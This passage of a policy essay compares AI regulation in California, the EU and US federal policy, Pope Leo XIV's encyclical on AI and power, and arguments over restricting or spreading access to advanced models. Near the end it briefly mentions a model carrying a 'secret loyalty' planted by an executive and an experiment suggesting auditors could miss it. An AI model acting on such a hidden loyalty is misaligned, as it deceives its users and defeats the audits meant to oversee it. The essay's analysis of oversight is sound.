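Companies resisted rules based on this framing that would have made them pay for harm, and at least one company accepted rules that mostly require paperwork. OpenAI's endorsement fits this narrow conclusion better than the broader one O'Sullivan might draw from it, that companies welcome talk of catastrophe.

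All three state laws may be short-lived. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government could challenge them under an executive order by President Trump. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by December 2026. California's lawmakers meanwhile proposed new bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of developers.

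### Two kinds of rule in Europe

The European Union's AI Act covers both concerns. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Governments and members of the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

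| Rules | Who must comply | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Bans, for example on social scoring** | Anyone selling or using such systems | Since February 2025 |
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing** | Makers and users of the system | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| **High-risk AI in products such as medical devices** | Mainly makers of the product | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
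| **Telling people that they are dealing with AI** | Makers and users of the system | Since August 2026 |
| **General-purpose models** | Developers of the model | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

Critics who focus on present harms have the most reason to want the rules on high-risk uses. If an employer used software to rank applicants, its maker would have to manage the software's risks and check its data, and a person would have to oversee it. These rules apply according to the decision a system affects, regardless of the size of the model behind it, so they avoid the objection that Newsom raised against SB 1047.

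The EU has postponed these same rules, and its Council gave final approval to the delay in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties for the eight listed categories of use did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendment only delayed the rules. Unlike most critics of the industry, she thinks the law requires too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not fix.

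*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The 2026 break-ins may give the Commission its first big case, but the Act exempts some research and testing that takes place before a model goes on sale, so it is unclear how far these powers reach.

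The chapter on general-purpose models reflects concerns other than AI takeover. Developers of nearly all such models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. These duties respond to the complaint that companies treat other people's work as free to take. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must test for serious dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety.

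Scholars have read European policy in opposite ways. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the AI Act to critical scholarship and describe it as a law about present harms. Bareis and colleagues see concern about existential risk gaining influence in Brussels, and cite Yoshua Bengio's appointment to chair a group working on the code of practice for general-purpose models. Both can be right, because the first reading fits the 2021 proposal and the second fits part of what lawmakers added later.

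### Whether lawmakers neglected present harms

O'Sullivan claims that political attention to large future systems takes attention away from harms people already suffer. One of the main American examples is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. These requirements were among the few parts that bound private companies directly. Much of the rest instructed federal agencies to act on discrimination, privacy, fraud, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI.

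The order therefore partly supports O'Sullivan's argument, because its firmest requirements concerned the largest models. But Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025. That ended both the civil-rights instructions and the reporting rule, which is hard to explain as one concern crowding out the other.

California's record counts more clearly against him. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, the year's best-known attempt to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, Newsom signed over a dozen smaller bills about present harms, on what he called specific, known risks. The number of laws does not measure attention, and SB 1047 certainly received more of it than any of the others. But this record still does not support the claim that attention to catastrophe prevents other legislation, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments likewise found little sign of such an effect in public opinion.

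Europe is the best case for O'Sullivan's argument, because the rules for general-purpose models now apply while most of those for high-risk uses have been delayed. But supporters of the delay argued for simplification and European competitiveness, as Raposo describes, rather than for governments to concentrate on superintelligence. The same amendment also addressed present harms by adding restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

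Much of the opposition to both kinds of rules rested on a different argument, that regulation would slow growth or help foreign rivals. People who worry about biased hiring software and people who worry about AI takeover have lost more often to opponents making this argument than to each other. The argument, which is close to Andreessen's view, contributed to the veto of SB 1047, the repeal of Biden's order and the delay in Europe. It also underlies federal opposition to the state laws, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes to concern about overregulation.

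### The pope's combined account

The most prominent attempt to join these concerns is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Pope Leo XIV, 2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching dated 15 May. Its third chapter is titled "Technology and Dominance", and the dominance it describes is mostly that of people. Leo writes that major economic and technological actors, not states, often control platforms, data and computing power, and so determine who can take part in digital life. Such power tends to escape public oversight when only a few hold it.

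He also asks whose values an aligned AI would have. If the people who control AI choose its morality, he argues, their moral vision becomes the "invisible infrastructure" of the systems everyone else uses. He wants open debate about the ethical frameworks companies build into their models, and a political process that can slow things down. In Pettit's terms, anyone who could change those values would dominate the people using the systems, even if they used that power kindly.

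*In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (Religion News Service, 2026) reports that Leo describes a "new face" of colonialism that not only dominates bodies but also appropriates health records, genetic maps and demographic information. He calls such data "the new rare earths of power". His account is close to that of Couldry and Mejias, though he puts more weight on medical data than on clicks and purchases.

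A pope's use of the word is awkward because Spain based its claim to the Americas on a grant from Pope Alexander VI. Spain set out that claim in the Requerimiento, the proclamation that Mejias and Couldry compare with a website's terms and conditions. Leo acknowledges part of the Church's record by asking pardon for how long it took to condemn slavery, and this gives him some authority on how a doctrine can excuse taking other people's land and labour.

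His remedies for data are less clear. He wants individuals to decide who uses data about them and for whose benefit, but he also wants societies to manage data as a common good. These aims would conflict if a hospital patient refused to share her records with a research service that needed everybody's. A community might settle such conflicts for itself, as Te Hiku Media did with its Māori recordings, but somebody has to decide who belongs to the community and who speaks for it.

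Leo's best-known phrase is that the world must "disarm" AI. He explains this as preventing technology from "dominating humanity" and, in the next sentence, writes about freeing it from monopolies. He connects the criticism of companies to the criticism of colonialism and of rivalry between states. Although "dominating humanity" sounds like a warning about machines, his account is less complete than it first seems, because the chapter has little on AI systems seizing power for themselves. He insists that these systems understand nothing and have no conscience.

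The encyclical binds no government, and it is too early to point to a law that resulted from it. At its launch, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke beside Pope Leo and said that AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. The admission is notable because Anthropic writes the moral framework for its own models, a practice that Leo wants to open to public debate.

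### Restricting access or spreading it

These framings conflict most sharply over who should have the most capable AI. People who mainly fear misuse or takeover have reason to limit it to a few holders so that governments can monitor it, while those who mainly fear domination by companies or rulers have reason to make it widely available.

In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued for spreading power over AI in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he thinks a handful of private companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the most advanced systems and what research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training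 competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to Anthropic's belief that it had the right to make it.

He proposes a research commons, in which academics and companies would share very large amounts of computing power and access to leading models. He admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but says it would let scientists study these models without joining one of those companies. He does not support openness at any cost. He also has a commercial interest, since Databricks sells tools that help customers build their own AI.

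Konwinski's main historical example is the internet, whose inventors kept its basic protocols open to everyone. That openness allowed thousands of new businesses, but a few companies still came to dominate search, social media and online advertising, and critics now call those companies colonisers. Open foundations may therefore be necessary to keep power dispersed, but they are not sufficient.

He argues that openness improves safety by letting more people find mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. A simple calculation shows how much safer it would have to make each organisation. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with a very dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 3 per cent a year if three organisations have such a model, and about 26 per cent if thirty do. Outside scrutiny would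 have to make each of the thirty about ten times safer to bring the risk back down to 3 per cent.

Scrutiny might achieve that for accidents that careful study can prevent. It would do much less against an organisation that wanted to cause harm, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. However, the calculation leaves out the danger of concentrated power, which is Konwinski's main concern. Going from one organisation to three would end a monopoly while adding fairly little risk, whereas going from three to thirty would add much more risk and might disperse power only a little further.

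Access can also be partial. A university can study a model through a secure connection without owning a copy, and a hospital can use one without being able to alter it. Leo calls for universal access to technology and an end to the race to build ever more powerful systems. He could have both if most people could use AI but not build the most dangerous kinds. But someone would still have to decide which researchers to trust. If the companies decide, they can exclude their critics, and if a government decides, it gains some of the power that nonplus and Hadshar fear.

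SB 53 takes a small step towards spreading access by providing for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers an alternative to renting from large companies. That part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The cluster would weaken the companies' control over research, and it would pose little risk of takeover as long as it stayed well behind them.

### Where the remedies agree

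Some measures help against several dangers at once, because they make it harder for anyone to act in secret.

| Measure | AI takeover | Power of companies | A ruler or small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public safety plans and incident reports** | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| **Independent audits** | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless the plotters choose the auditor |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Helps | Helps | Helps |
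| **Rules on high-risk uses** | Little effect | Helps | Helps where they bind police and officials |
| **Restricting the best models to a few organisations** | Probably helps | Makes it worse | Makes it worse |
| **Public computing for researchers** | Unclear | Helps | Little effect |

People who agree on little else support the top three rows. Leo asks for independent oversight and for clear responsibility at every stage. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

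Under SB 53, however, developers disclose information mostly to the state. Incident reports and employees' complaints are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This makes unreleased models less secret, though officials still depend on the developers' own assessments.

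Audits could check such assessments. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the draft Great American AI Act would require assessment by an independent third party, whereas the EU lets manufacturers declare that their own products comply. The draft would strengthen this safeguard but override the states that have gone furthest in building others. Marks's experiment also suggests that auditors might miss a secret loyalty if the law did not guarantee them access to the model's internal workings or training data.

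Whistleblowers can reveal information that auditors never receive. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but only if those employees' job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing this protection. An engineer on another team who discovered that an executive had planted a secret loyalty in a model would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. The new protection would also not cover the contract workers in Nairobi who read violent text for OpenAI.

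SB 53 lets protected employees report to either the state's attorney general or a federal authority. That choice would matter if the danger were an alliance between a company and the president, because the employee could report it to the state attorney general, who answers to neither.

Both laws largely leave out governments' own most dangerous uses of AI. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. These omissions may reflect limited legal authority, since California has little power over the US military and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members. But the routes to extreme power that nonplus considers most likely involve heads of government, and only national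 legislatures can impose the missing limits.
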